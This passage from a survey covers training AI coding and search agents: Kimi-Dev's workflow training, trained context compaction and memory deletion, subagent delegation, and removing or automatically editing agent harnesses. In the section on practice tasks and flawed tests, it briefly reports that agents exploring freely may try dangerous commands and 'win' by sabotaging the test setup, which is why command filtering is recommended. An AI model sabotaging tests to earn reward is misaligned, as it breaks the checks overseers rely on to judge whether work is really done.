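In 2024, Agentless exemplified the fixed-pipeline approach to bug fixing, while SWE-agent exemplified the free loop, in which the model chooses each step. The usual SWE-agent prompt suggests five stages: explore the repository, reproduce the error with a script, edit the code, rerun the script, and try edge cases. But the model can go back, redo a stage, or stop whenever it judges the task complete.

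*Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists scores for the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet under both approaches. The model solved 50.8% of SWE-bench Verified in an Agentless-style workflow and 49.0% in SWE-agent. The workflow generated 40 candidate patches and 40 tests for each issue and chose among them, while the agent had one attempt. The agent therefore roughly matched the workflow with far fewer tries, even though the model predates most of the training described here.

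The large developers then trained models for this work, but it is hard to tell how much of their scores comes from the model and how much from the software around it. OpenAI's o3, for example, reached 69.1% in the company's in-house harness. OpenAI later adapted o3 into codex-1, the model behind its Codex coding agent. Among open projects, DeepSWE (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 32-billion-parameter model as an agent that chooses its own steps, and Yang and colleagues list its score as 42.2%.

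Yang and colleagues note that direct training of a free agent often becomes unstable or collapses once runs exceed a few dozen steps. The starting model also matters a great deal, because a general-purpose model may fail to use its tools or repeat the same few actions indefinitely.

### Kimi-Dev: a fixed workflow as preparation for a free agent

Yang and colleagues trained a model in a fixed workflow, where each step is a single question with a checkable answer, and then measured how much this training helped it work as an agent that chooses its own steps.

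The model was trained from Qwen2.5-72B-Base to perform two roles. As BugFixer, it names the files that need changing and writes a patch. As TestWriter, it finds the right test file and adds a test that reproduces the bug. For the invoice crash, BugFixer would reply with a corrected `dates.py`, and TestWriter would reply separately with a test that exports an invoice dated 29 February.

Training had three stages. Yang and colleagues first continued the model's general training on about 150 billion tokens derived largely from real code changes on GitHub, leaving out every repository in the test set. They then trained it to imitate the reasoning of another model, DeepSeek-R1. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, but only on the editing step, because the model was already good at finding files. Each rollout was a single long reply with no tool calls, and the prompt contained the full text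 of the chosen files. A patch earned a reward of 1 if it passed all the reference tests and 0 otherwise. A test earned a reward of 1 if it failed on the original code and passed after the reference repair was applied.

The finished model solved 60.4% of SWE-bench Verified within the workflow, the project's best-known figure. But with one patch and one test per issue, it solved 48.0%. The other 12.4 points came from software that ran 40 patches against 40 tests and selected the patch with the highest score:

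S_i = Σ_j FP(i,j) / Σ_j F(j) + Σ_j PP(i,j) / Σ_j P(j)

Here i is a patch and j is one of the tests the model wrote. F(j) and P(j) count the failures and passes when the program runs test j with the rest of its test file on the original code. FP(i,j) counts the failures that patch i turns into passes, and PP(i,j) counts the passes it preserves. The first fraction measures how much of the reported bug the patch fixes, and the second measures how much working behaviour it preserves. None of this changes the weights, so the rise from 48.0% to 60.4% comes from scaffolding, even though the model had learned to write both the patches and the tests. Yang and colleagues show the effect of the reinforcement learning itself in two curves, with success rate and reply length both rising.

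Fine-tuning on 5,016 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet working in SWE-agent turned Kimi-Dev into an agent that chooses its own steps, without any reinforcement learning on whole multi-step tasks. The resulting agent solved 48.6% of issues in a single attempt of up to 100 turns. Given ten attempts, it solved 74.0% at least once, while the fixed workflow needed thirty attempts to reach 73.8%.

In the most informative experiment, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the original Qwen model, and the model after each of the three training stages, on the same recorded runs. The original model reached its best single-attempt score with about 400 million tokens of these runs. The fully trained model matched that score with about 8.4 million tokens, or roughly 100 runs, so workflow training had reduced the demonstrations needed by a factor of 48.

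Reinforcement learning was only partly responsible for these results. After training on 200 recorded runs, the version from the end of the first stage matched the later ones. Without any recorded runs, the version from before reinforcement learning performed better as an agent outside the workflow than the version from after it. Yang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had fitted the model too closely to the workflow's input and output format.

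To see where in a run the improvement occurred, they also had another model, Kimi K2, label the stages of each run. They counted how many issues the agent had solved by the end of its first fix, before it reran any tests. The counts cover three runs on the benchmark's 500 issues.

| Starting point before fine-tuning | Solved at first fix | Added by the end of the run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 484 | 94 | 578 |
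| Kimi-Dev, all stages | 605 | 113 | 718 |

Workflow training mainly made the model better at getting the repair right the first time. Of the 140 additional solutions, 121 were already in place at the first fix. Training also helped slightly with recovery. Of the attempts still unsolved after the first fix, later steps solved a net total of about 9% for the original model and 13% for Kimi-Dev. The fully trained version also kept making progress beyond 70 turns, while the original model's gains tailed off at around 50.

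The four-way comparison shows that the whole recipe strengthened the free agent, but it can't show that the model learned to reconsider its work in the fixed workflow alone and then carried the habit over. The habit may also have come from the first stage's training data. About 10 billion tokens of that data were simulated agent runs, which Yang and colleagues repeated four times, so they made up more than a quarter of the total. In these runs, the agent opened files unrelated to the bug, and the researchers inserted remarks in which it realised that the file didn't need to change. They had therefore written at least one form of self-correction into the training text by hand. The prompt's five stages also include habits such as rerunning the tests.

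### Practice tasks and flawed tests

The fullest open account of agent training from 2026, by Raoof and colleagues, describes a method that relies mainly on imitation. Their 32-billion-parameter model solved 54.0% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 41.9% for the strongest earlier model with open training data. On Terminal-Bench 2.0 the two models scored almost the same, at 26.2% and 25.1%.

In preliminary experiments, Raoof and colleagues compared 95 sources of practice tasks by training the same 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 recorded runs from each, keeping the teacher and harness fixed. The choice of source changed results by up to 30 points on a 100-issue sample of SWE-bench Verified. Coding tasks raised scores on that benchmark, while people's questions about computer administration helped more on Terminal-Bench. Using a language model to make the tasks harder or clearer did not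 improve results. The tasks the teacher works on evidently have a large effect on what a model learns from its recorded runs.

Reinforcement learning depends just as heavily on the tests that decide the reward. Some of Kimi-Dev's generated tests received full marks while covering only part of the bug. One test checked only one of the two places where the fault could appear. The TestWriter's measured improvement during training therefore overstates its real improvement.

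An agent with a command line can also interfere with the tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes training on about 280 SWE-bench tasks in a sandbox without network access, with a reward that depends only on the tests. It warns that an agent exploring freely will try dangerous commands, and it recommends filtering its commands, partly to stop it from "winning" by sabotaging the test setup. Nobody scripts this behaviour either, and the reward that reinforces careful checking would also reinforce successful sabotage.

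Some researchers now deliberately train models to recover from failed repairs. *FC-SWE* (2026) uses complete runs to teach a model what to do after a check on its patch, so the task includes continuing after a failed repair. This might be worthwhile because Kimi-Dev's training improved the first fix much more than the steps that followed.

### Better training or better scaffolds

In 2025, people who follow the testing of AI capabilities argued about how much a well-built harness helped. They worried about overhang, the ability a model could already show if someone trained or equipped it better. An evaluator who misses this ability will underestimate the model.

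One side argued that tuning harnesses by hand had improved performance little for the effort involved. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, put considerable effort into improving its harnesses on its own tasks and beat many of the commercial ones available at the time, but this gained less than waiting six months for developers to train better models. Claude Opus 4 reportedly solved about 67% of SWE-bench with only a command line, against 74% for the best reported result, so a more sophisticated harness could add little.

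Defenders of scaffolding replied that Cursor and Claude Code exist because scaffolding is useful. They added that METR isn't a coding-agent company, so its difficulties are weak evidence of what a specialised company can achieve. Sceptics answered that model developers advertise SWE-bench scores and the makers of coding products mostly don't. On this view, a commercial harness may be very useful to a working programmer without making much difference on a benchmark of self-contained bugs. The sceptics conceded that overhang from training itself was a real risk, because reasoning models had shown how much developers could still gain from better post-training.

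The comparisons above mostly support waiting, at least for benchmark performance. Yang and colleagues list three successive Claude Sonnet models in the same type of harness, SWE-agent, with scores rising from 49.0% in October 2024 to 62.3% in February 2025 and 72.7% in May 2025. Those models may have differed in more than their post-training. The Search-R1 comparison avoids this problem on a smaller scale, because its prompted and trained versions start from the same model.

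But a trained model can still benefit from scaffolding. *Kimi-Dev*'s selection among 40 patches is one example, and ASearcher, the search agent in *Unlocking Long-Horizon Agentic Search with Large-Scale End-to-End RL*, is another. After reinforcement learning with basic search tools, ASearcher scored 58.1 on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. Adding a tool that summarises pages and combining the answers from 16 parallel runs raised the score to 71.8 without further training. On xBench, a second search benchmark, the score rose from 51.1 to 75.0. Much of the gain came from extra computation, and another model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the summaries, so the results aren't evidence that a cleverer sequence of steps would have done as well.

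Scaffolding that dictates the steps also goes out of date quickly. Moonshot AI says it trained Kimi-Researcher end to end partly because prompt-based workflows are tied to particular model versions and need frequent manual updates. A company selling a coding tool may accept this, because it can't ship next year's model today, and six months of better performance may justify a harness that the next model makes redundant.

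## Memory management and delegation as trained behaviour

Kimi-Researcher could run past 50 steps because the software around it removed old documents from its context. An agent whose task outgrows its context window has to discard some of what it has read or delegate part of the work to another agent with an empty window. Programmers at first scripted both, and researchers have since trained models to do parts of each.

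### Why long tasks overflow the window

Every tool call adds a command and its output to the context. In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave one of their coding agents a window of 80,000 tokens and up to 250 turns per task. A 250-turn run would fit in that window only if each turn added no more than 320 tokens on average, and a single test log can be longer than that.

Developers have responded with larger windows, some of a million tokens or more. In the classic design, a model compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the computation. Accuracy also falls well before the window is full. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (Sandlund, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on OOLONG-synth, a benchmark of counting and comparison questions about a long document. The model's score fell from 71.8% on documents of 10,000 tokens to 47.9% at 320,000,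 although its window could hold a million.

### Four ways to make room

Suppose the agent fixing the invoice bug has traced the fault to `dates.py` and tried an edit that broke another test. Its context window is now almost full.

The crudest remedy is for the harness to delete the oldest text. This takes almost no computation, but it doesn't account for what the text was for. If the harness deletes the discovery about `dates.py`, the agent will go back to `export.py` and start again. A more selective version clears only old tool outputs and keeps the model's own remarks. Sandlund cites results in which this did about as well as summarising.

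Another option is a scripted summary. When the history reaches a set length, the harness prompts the model to summarise it, then starts a fresh context containing the summary. According to Sandlund, this is the default in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. The summary preserves more of what matters, provided the model can predict which information later steps will need.

The harness can also save the history or notes outside the window and give the model a tool to look things up. MemGPT (2023) worked this way, using function calls to move text in and out of the window much as an operating system moves data between memory and disk. This preserves the full record, but the agent has to recognise when it needs information that is no longer in the window.

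The last remedy keeps the summary and trains the model to write it. This doesn't require defining a good summary in advance, because the model's performance on the rest of the task is used to judge the summary.

### How the reward reaches a summary

In CompactionRL, compaction begins when

C − |h| < T

where C is the size of the window, |h| is the length of the history and T is a reserve of 10,240 tokens. With the 80,000-token window, this happens at about 70,000 tokens. The harness appends a fixed instruction to summarise, and the model writes a summary S. The harness then builds a new context:

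new context = system prompt ⊕ S ⊕ last two turns

The sign ⊕ means joining texts end to end. Nothing else from the run remains in the model's context. This reset can happen up to three times in a rollout, so one attempt can use up to four windows' worth of text.

Suppose two attempts at the invoice bug reach this point. The first summary records that the leap-year check in `dates.py` is wrong and that the first edit broke the month-end test. The second records only that some tests are failing. Working from the second summary, the agent repeats the bad edit, runs out of turns and earns a reward of 0. The first attempt passes the tests and earns 1. The model wrote both summaries, so the update makes the first more probable and the second less. Li and colleagues added no separate reward for summary quality because they thought a hand-designed measure might miss details that matter for continuing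 the task.

Compaction complicates training in other ways. GRPO has to wait for the slowest rollout in each group, and rollouts with different numbers of compactions vary widely in length. Li and colleagues therefore returned to PPO, which let them use one rollout per task. They also gave every token equal weight, because averaging by segment (a stretch of work between compactions, or a summary) would have given more weight to rollouts with more compactions.

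The training program handles each segment separately and attaches the final reward to the end of each. An early summary then looks as though success followed immediately. To correct for this, Li and colleagues shrink its advantage:

A = (γλ)^N · A_segment

Here N is the number of tokens the model wrote after that segment, and γλ is slightly below 1. If γλ were 0.9999 and the model wrote another 10,000 tokens, the segment would keep about 37% of its advantage. Without this correction, the larger model's score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 66.4% to 63.0%. Without equal weighting of tokens, it fell to 60.0%, almost exactly its score before reinforcement learning.

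### What training the summaries added

Li and colleagues trained two models, GLM-4.5-Air (106 billion parameters) and GLM-4.7-Flash (30 billion), and tested both on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, with compaction on in every test.

| Reinforcement learning | Air, SWE-bench | Air, Terminal-Bench | Flash, SWE-bench | Flash, Terminal-Bench |
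|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8 | 21.3 | 50.5 | 13.5 |
| Without compaction | 62.5 | 23.6 | 48.2 | 12.4 |
| With compaction, summaries left out of the update | 64.5 | 21.7 | 54.5 | 12.4 |
| Full CompactionRL | 66.4 | 26.2 | 56.0 | 20.2 |

GLM-4.5-Air gained 6.6 points overall on SWE-bench Verified, but only the last 1.9 came from training the summaries. The standard deviation between test runs was as high as 2.4 points, so the 1.9-point gain is weak evidence on its own. The Terminal-Bench results are stronger evidence, because training the summaries added 4.5 points for the larger model and 7.8 for the smaller one.

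Another experiment shows more directly how much an agent's performance depends on its summaries. Li and colleagues kept GLM-4.7-Flash as the working agent and changed only the model that wrote its summaries. The agent solved 49.0% of the SWE-bench tasks with the worst of three summarisers and 55.5% with the best, although it averaged only about one summary per task.

The summaries also grew longer and more detailed when the training update included them, and shrank when the update excluded them. In one failed run by a model trained without compaction, the summary presented an old database error as current even though a later test run had succeeded, and the agent kept debugging a problem that no longer existed.

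The resulting skill is specific to working from summaries. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised GLM-4.7-Flash's score without compaction from 47.3% to 52.5%, but with compaction the trained model did worse than the untrained one. After CompactionRL, GLM-4.5-Air solved 61.8% of the SWE-bench tasks with a 160,000-token window and no compaction, compared with 66.4% with summaries and half the window. The 66.4% score was still higher than the 64.0% of a model trained and tested with the larger window. The developers of GLM-5.2, a 750-billion-parameter model, have used CompactionRL in its training.

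### Learning when to forget

In CompactionRL, the harness triggers each summary and supplies a prompt listing nine headings to cover. Zhang, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory as Action*, gave the model more control. Their system, MemAct, labels every step in the history with an ID and provides a tool that takes a list of IDs to delete and a note to replace them. In the invoice task, the model might delete the folder listing and the contents of `export.py`, and write a note that the fault is in `dates.py`. The model can call the tool at any point, and can later delete the note too.

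Zhang and colleagues found that without training on this tool, even OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 ignored it, called it repeatedly or lost their place after using it. To produce examples for imitation, they prompted DeepSeek-V3.1 with a gentle reminder once the context passed 8,000 tokens and a strict one past 16,000. They kept the successful runs and removed the reminders from the text, so the model trained on it learned to act without them. They then applied reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for success and a penalty of 0.1 for breaking a limit, such as letting the context exceed 20,000 tokens.

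Deletion complicates the training update because, in a transcript of the whole run, the text the model wrote after a deletion follows text it could no longer see. Zhang and colleagues split each rollout at every deletion and paired each piece with the context the model had when it wrote that piece. They assigned every piece the advantage of the whole rollout.

They tested the method on bundles of search questions, which the agent had to answer in one run. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly. All rows use the same 14-billion-parameter starting model, and the token counts are averages over bundles of two to eight questions.

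| Memory method | Two questions | Eight questions | Tokens per bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Untrained model* | | | |
| Keep everything | 51.0 | 37.8 | 65,000 |
| Keep the last 8,000 tokens | 51.7 | 47.5 | 38,000 |
| The same, plus a summary of the rest | 54.0 | 47.1 | 41,000 |
| External store of linked notes | 43.0 | 33.9 | 39,000 |
| *Trained model* | | | |
| Keep everything | 62.5 | 39.3 | 193,000 |
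| MemAct, imitation only | 65.2 | 49.3 | 94,000 |
| MemAct, full training | 66.0 | 54.3 | 82,000 |
| MemAct, forced to act every five turns | 67.2 | 51.6 | 70,000 |

On bundles of eight questions, an untrained model that dropped old text beat a trained one that kept everything. The task favours forgetting because the questions in a bundle are independent, so a model needs little from earlier questions to answer later ones. Adding a scripted summary did not improve on dropping text alone here, and the external store did worse than no memory management, though a different design might do better.

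MemAct's full training used bundles of at most three questions, so its result on bundles of eight suggests that it learned a general habit rather than a memorised pattern. How much reinforcement learning contributed is less certain, because the paper's text reports an average gain of 10.6 points over imitation, but the figures in its results table imply 3.8. Choosing when to act added only 0.9 points on average over the five-turn schedule, which could easily be chance. CompactionRL's fixed trigger may therefore reduce its performance very little, since most of the benefit seems to come from learning what to keep.

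### OpenAI's claim for Codex

OpenAI brought trained compaction into a commercial product in November 2025. *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) describes the model as OpenAI's first "natively trained to operate across multiple context windows" through compaction. The Codex application automatically compacts the session whenever it approaches the context limit, until the task is done. OpenAI reports work over millions of tokens and internal runs of more than 24 hours.

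OpenAI doesn't describe its training method, so the model may have learned from examples, rewards or both. It scored 77.9% on SWE-bench Verified, against 73.7% for GPT-5.1-Codex, but it also ran at a higher reasoning setting, and compaction was on in every test, so outsiders can't tell from these scores how much the training contributed. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that OpenAI also shared no details of the day-long tasks. Li and colleagues' experiments make the claim plausible, but they don't show how large the effect is in OpenAI's model.

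### From scripted planners to trained delegation

A subagent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of a task. In the formal account from *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (2026), the tool software creates a new context from the task description, and the subagent makes its own tool calls in that context.

The main agent receives only the subagent's last response. A subagent can therefore read 50,000 tokens of source code and add 200 to the main agent's context window, so delegation is a form of memory management as well as a way to save time.

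In scripted delegation, a programmer decides how to divide the work. One model call produces a list of subtasks, a program starts a worker for each, and a final call combines the replies. OpenAI used a fixed division like this in 2021 to summarise books with a version of GPT-3 that had a 2,048-token window. The model summarised sections of each book, then summarised the summaries. Moonshot AI's product page *Agent Swarm* traces the company's interest in multi-agent systems to an employee who was automating the collection of stock data. After writing 100 lines of if-else code, she realised that she was building a multi-agent system by hand.

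Models that haven't been trained to divide up a task don't do it well. Sandlund gave several models tools for reading part of a document and for starting copies of themselves. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 delegated only sporadically. They sometimes tried to read a document longer than their context window, or passed the original question on unchanged. Claude Opus 4.6 divided documents more sensibly but started so many subagents that a 100-question test used up $300 of credit, and it still overcounted.

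### Kimi K2.5's agent swarm

Moonshot AI used reinforcement learning to train its Kimi K2.5 model to delegate. The model being trained, the orchestrator, can start subagents as one of its actions. The subagents run on earlier versions of the model, which training doesn't update. The training program masks their replies, as it would mask test logs. This setup avoids having to decide which subagent deserves credit for a correct answer.

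The reward has three terms:

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

r_perf scores the final result. r_parallel rewards starting subagents, because an orchestrator that rarely tries delegation can settle into doing everything itself. On its own, this term would encourage the model to start subagents for no purpose, so r_finish rewards subtasks that the subagents complete. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, which leaves only the result to count.

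Moonshot AI also limited the length of each attempt by its critical steps:

critical steps = Σ_t (S_main,t + max_i S_sub,i,t)

The critical-step count for each stage is the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent. Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to start three subagents, which need 10, 10 and 40 steps. The stage takes 41 critical steps, but it would take only 21 if the same work were divided evenly. The training prompts didn't tell the model to work in parallel, but many of the tasks were too large to finish one step at a time within the limit.

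The company reports that the swarm raised K2.5's score from 60.6% to 78.4% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, and from 72.7% to 79.0% on WideSearch, which involves collecting many items. It also reports that the swarm reached a given WideSearch score 3 to 4.5 times faster than a single agent, with the largest speedup at the highest target score.

The swarm's gain on BrowseComp is smaller against a better baseline. A single K2.5 agent scored 74.9% with the crudest form of memory management, in which the harness discards the accumulated history when the context overflows. The swarm scored 3.5 points higher. The results also do not include the same model directing subagents before it was trained to do so. Accuracy and the use of parallel subagents rose together during training, which suggests that the model learned something about delegation, but some of the gain must come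 from using more agents.

*SwarmBench* (2026) compares models as orchestrators, measuring how many subagents run at once separately from how much time they save. K2.5 ran more subagents in parallel than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but didn't save more time. Extra subagents don't help if they repeat one another's work or wait for the same result.

K2.5's swarm had up to 100 subagents and 1,500 steps, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6* raises these limits to 300 and 4,000. *Kimi K3* describes an analysis of 391 gravitational-wave events with more than 20 subagents at once. These figures don't show whether larger swarms give better answers.

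There is little public evidence from other companies. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a May 2026 survey, identifies K2.5 as the only industrial system in its pool whose developer had disclosed training the orchestrator this way. Sandlund cites later disclosures by OpenAI that it has also trained models to work together.

### Learning to delegate from examples

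Sandlund trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model by imitation, with a context window of only 8,000 tokens per agent. From the training examples, the model learned to split a document in half repeatedly when order didn't matter, and to pass a running record from one agent to the next when it did.

One training question asks how many sections of a document contain more sentences with a proper noun than without. The first agent can't pass this question on unchanged, because a section may be split between two agents, so the skill here is in wording the subtask. The agent has to realize that each subagent must return two counts for every section, one of sentences with a proper noun and one of sentences without, and write instructions that still work after several more rounds of delegation.

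On OOLONG-synth documents of 320,000 tokens, the trained model scored 47.0%, against 47.9% for GPT-5.4 with the whole document in its context window. At 160,000 tokens it trailed by 9 points. Each score rests on 30 questions, so both the 9-point gap and the near-tie could be due to chance. On one task in RULER, an easier benchmark, the model had to find the most common words in a text, and its score fell from 100% to 18% as documents grew, because its subagents were returning shortened lists that left out the words it needed.

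Sandlund also tried reinforcement learning after the imitation stage, with a language model grading the subagents' work. The results were erratic, and the model drifted towards simpler strategies that lowered its scores. Unlike Moonshot AI, he trained the subagents along with the agent that started them, which again made it hard to tell which agent was responsible for a result. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) avoids this problem much as Moonshot AI did, by training only a 4-billion-parameter model, which divides work among larger models that stay unchanged.

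### The decision and the machinery

For memory and delegation, the split between the model and its harness looks like this.

| Function | What the model can learn | What the harness provides |
|---|---|---|
| Compaction | What to put in the summary | A token count, a trigger and the rebuilt context |
| Selective deletion | When to delete, which steps, and what note to leave | IDs for the steps, and the deletion itself |
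| Notes in files | What to save and when to look it up | Storage and search |
| Delegation | Whether to split the work, and how to word each subtask | New contexts, running processes and the return of results |

The weights don't change while an agent works, so they can't hold what the agent discovered an hour ago. If a summary omits the failed edit to `dates.py` and the harness keeps no copy of the history, the agent can only find out that the edit fails by trying it again. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest adding retrieval from an external store to the model's memory actions. The model would also have to learn when to distrust its own summary.

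Delegation depends on the harness both to run subagent processes and to limit them. Training might have taught Opus 4.6 to start fewer subagents, but a spending cap in the harness would have stopped it at whatever amount Sandlund chose.

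## What developers have removed from the harness and what has to stay

If a model has learned to decide the order of its own steps, its developer should be able to delete the software that used to decide it. Anthropic has published the most detailed first-hand accounts of deleting such software, though they contain few measurements.

Showing that a new model has made a component unnecessary takes four results: the old and new models, each with and without the component. For a model m, the component's benefit is

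B(m) = score with the component − score without it

The component has become redundant if B(old) was clearly positive and B(new) is about zero. An engineer who tests only the new model can't tell whether the component became redundant or never helped.

### Anthropic's deletions

In November 2025, Anthropic described a harness for building software over many context windows, according to ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development*. One agent set up the project, and another added to it session by session. In March 2026, Anthropic published Prithvi Rajasekaran's account of a successor with three agents. A planner expands a request of a few sentences into a full specification, a generator builds the program, and an evaluator clicks through it in a browser and reports faults. Thariq Shihipar announced the largest deletion in July, in Anthropic's *The new rules of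 context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026).

| What engineers removed | What it compensated for | Model that no longer needed it | How they checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context resets, which replaced the agent with a fresh one and a handoff note | Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up early as it neared what it took to be its context limit | Opus 4.5 | They ran the old harness and no longer saw the habit |
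| Sprints, which made the generator build one feature at a time | Loss of coherence on long builds | Opus 4.6 | Rajasekaran reviewed finished programs |
| Evaluation after every sprint, replaced by evaluation at the end of the run | Bugs and missing features | Opus 4.6, on easier tasks | The same |
| Over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt | Poor judgement, for example about code comments | Opus 5 and Fable 5 | Internal coding tests, without published figures |

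The context resets became unnecessary with Opus 4.5 because the model lacked the fault that had made them useful, not because it had learned to clear its own context. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* calls them "dead weight" on that model. Compaction stayed in the harness.

Removing the sprints comes closer to absorption, because Opus 4.6 now divides up the work itself. It built a browser-based music production program, working coherently for over two hours without sprints. But Rajasekaran changed the model and the harness at about the same time, and he judged individual builds rather than scoring many. When he first tried to simplify the harness, he cut much of it at once, and he could neither match its earlier performance nor tell which parts had mattered. So he began removing one component at a time.

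### The 80% cut

Shihipar's figure overstates how much the models absorbed, because Anthropic only moved some of the deleted text. It put the instructions for code review and verification into skills that the model loads when it needs them, and the advice on using tools into the tools' descriptions. Other text was harmful, so deleting it would improve the harness whether or not the model had learned anything. Shihipar found requests in which the system prompt, a skill and the user gave conflicting instructions about comments. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Shihipar's colleague Cat Wu recalled a rule to verify every change to a user interface, which made little sense when the user wanted one string of text replaced.

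A clearer example of absorption is the old rule against comments longer than one short line. Shihipar says older models often wrote incorrect comments without such rules, so Anthropic accepted that the rules were sometimes wrong. The new prompt tells the model to match the surrounding code. Wu adds that only the most advanced models get the short prompt, while older ones keep the full version. The team evidently expects B(old) to be positive, though it hasn't published the scores. When Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, the prompt had shrunk by only about 10%, from 188 lines to 169, according to *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025).

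Shihipar reports "no measurable loss", but the tests could have missed a small loss, as happened with an earlier change. In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100. Weeks of internal testing had shown no regression, according to InfoQ (2026), but broader tests later found a 3% drop in quality on Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction after four days and attributed the harm to its combination with other prompt changes.

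Small losses are hard to see in ordinary benchmark runs. If an agent solves 70% of 500 tasks, the standard error of its score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2 percentage points, and the standard error of the difference between two independent runs is about 2.9 points. A true loss of 3 points would be hard to distinguish from chance. Each run would need almost 1,900 tasks for that loss to be twice the standard error. Wu told Willison that the team lacks "complete confidence" in its prompt changes and is still building tests for behaviour that users dislike, such as when the agent stops after two of five parts to ask whether to continue.

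### The absorb-and-delete cycle

McAteer describes these deletions as part of a repeating cycle. Models train inside a harness and learn to do some of what it does, engineers delete that part, and the next model trains in what remains. He proposes measuring how fast models are progressing by how much of a harness engineers can delete without losing capability. He suggests that the next functions to move into the model will be managing several agents, choosing tools and handling memory.

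His evidence for the training step is OpenAI's claim that it trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to work through compaction, and for the deletion step it is Anthropic's system prompt. Neither company has documented both steps for the same component. The SIRI experiments with removable skills cover the whole cycle, but only for a small model. For the commercial products, the link between training in the harness and deleting part of it is a reasonable inference.

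Engineers have also been adding scaffolding. Before simplifying his harness, Rajasekaran used it with Opus 4.5 to build a program for making video games, and gave the same request to a single agent. The harness cost over 20 times as much. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but the game in it didn't respond to the controls. The harness, which used three agents, worked from a 16-feature specification and produced a game he could play, though a wall blocked his way.

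With Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran kept the planner, because without it the generator started building straight away and produced a program with fewer features. The evaluator had become a waste of money on tasks the generator could do reliably alone, but it was still useful on harder ones. In the music program, it found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button captured no sound. Rajasekaran concludes that the range of useful harnesses "moves" as models improve, rather than shrinking. While Anthropic was cutting Claude Code's prompt, it also added automatic memory and tools whose definitions the model has to search for.

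McAteer's cycle allows for some of this, since he expects each new model to take on tasks that the last one couldn't do. But his measure counts only deletions, so a harness could score well on it while growing. He also predicts that the harness will end up mainly as an interface for getting human attention. That would require engineers to stop finding harder tasks where extra scaffolding helps, and Rajasekaran's experience gives no sign that this is happening.

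### Letting software edit the harness

Some researchers now have a model make these additions and deletions. In *HarnessX*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to rewrite the harness around a second model, whose weights stayed fixed in the main experiments. In each round, the second model attempted every task. Opus 4.6 then condensed the transcripts, listed possible changes, wrote candidate edits and criticised them. Finally, ordinary code accepted or rejected the edits, rejecting any that broke a task the agent had already solved.

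The table gives the percentage of tasks solved before editing and in the best later round. A task counts as solved if either of two attempts succeeds.

| Benchmark | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 83.6 → 94.8 | 76.9 → 97.8 | 53.0 → 97.0 |
| WebShop | 60.0 → 76.0 | 55.0 → 73.0 | 36.0 → 49.0 |
| GAIA | 73.8 → 83.5 | 73.8 → 73.8 | 20.3 → 37.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 55 tasks | 76.4 → 87.3 | 45.5 → 63.6 | 23.6 → 41.8 |
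| τ³-Bench, rule-bound dialogues | 89.6 → 95.0 | 76.2 → 90.7 | 93.5 → 94.6 |

The average gain of 14.5 points is probably an overestimate, because Chen and colleagues report the best round and test on the same tasks that guided the edits. Even so, a 9-billion-parameter model finished ahead of Sonnet 4.6 on ALFWorld, so a harness can still make up for much of what a model lacks on a narrow task. Chen and colleagues conclude that weaker models gain most, but on WebShop the weakest model gained least.

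Automatic editing can also clutter a harness. On the telecom part of τ³-Bench, Opus 4.6 added a reminder to the rules in each of five consecutive rounds. Its critic stage flagged the pattern but approved a sixth reminder, and compliance fell from 94.7% to 80.7% as the reminders conflicted with one another. On GAIA, the single harness around GPT-5.4 peaked at 73.8% and ended at 49.5%. When the program instead kept several harnesses and sent each task to the one with the best record on similar tasks, it reached 87.4%.

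In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues trained the Qwen model on the rollouts as well as editing the harness. They used GRPO to compare attempts at the same task under different versions of the harness. The model's best score was 41.7% on GAIA and 54.0% on WebShop, up from 37.4% and 49.0% with harness editing alone. They believe the model internalised strategies from successive harnesses. But the edited harness stayed in place throughout, so the model may just have learned to use it better.

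In *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026), an agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads the transcripts and chooses whether to rewrite the harness or train a small set of extra weights attached to gpt-oss-120b. On all three tasks, it edited the harness until progress stalled, then switched to training.

| Task | First harness | After harness edits | After training as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the charge in Chinese criminal cases, 191 options (% correct) | 13.5 | 50.0 | 70.1 |
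| Writing a fast program for a graphics chip (runtime in microseconds) | about 14,300 | 12,483 | 1,017 |
| Restoring missing gene-activity counts (score out of 1) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

The harness edits were mostly good software engineering, such as a parser that returned compiler errors to the model in a usable form. Hebbar and colleagues argue that training gave the model knowledge that no such edit could provide. The chip program is their strongest evidence, with a twelvefold speedup after harness edits had nearly stopped helping. The gene task is weaker evidence because the decisive change was two lines of code that rounded the counts to non-negative whole numbers, which an engineer could have put in a prompt.

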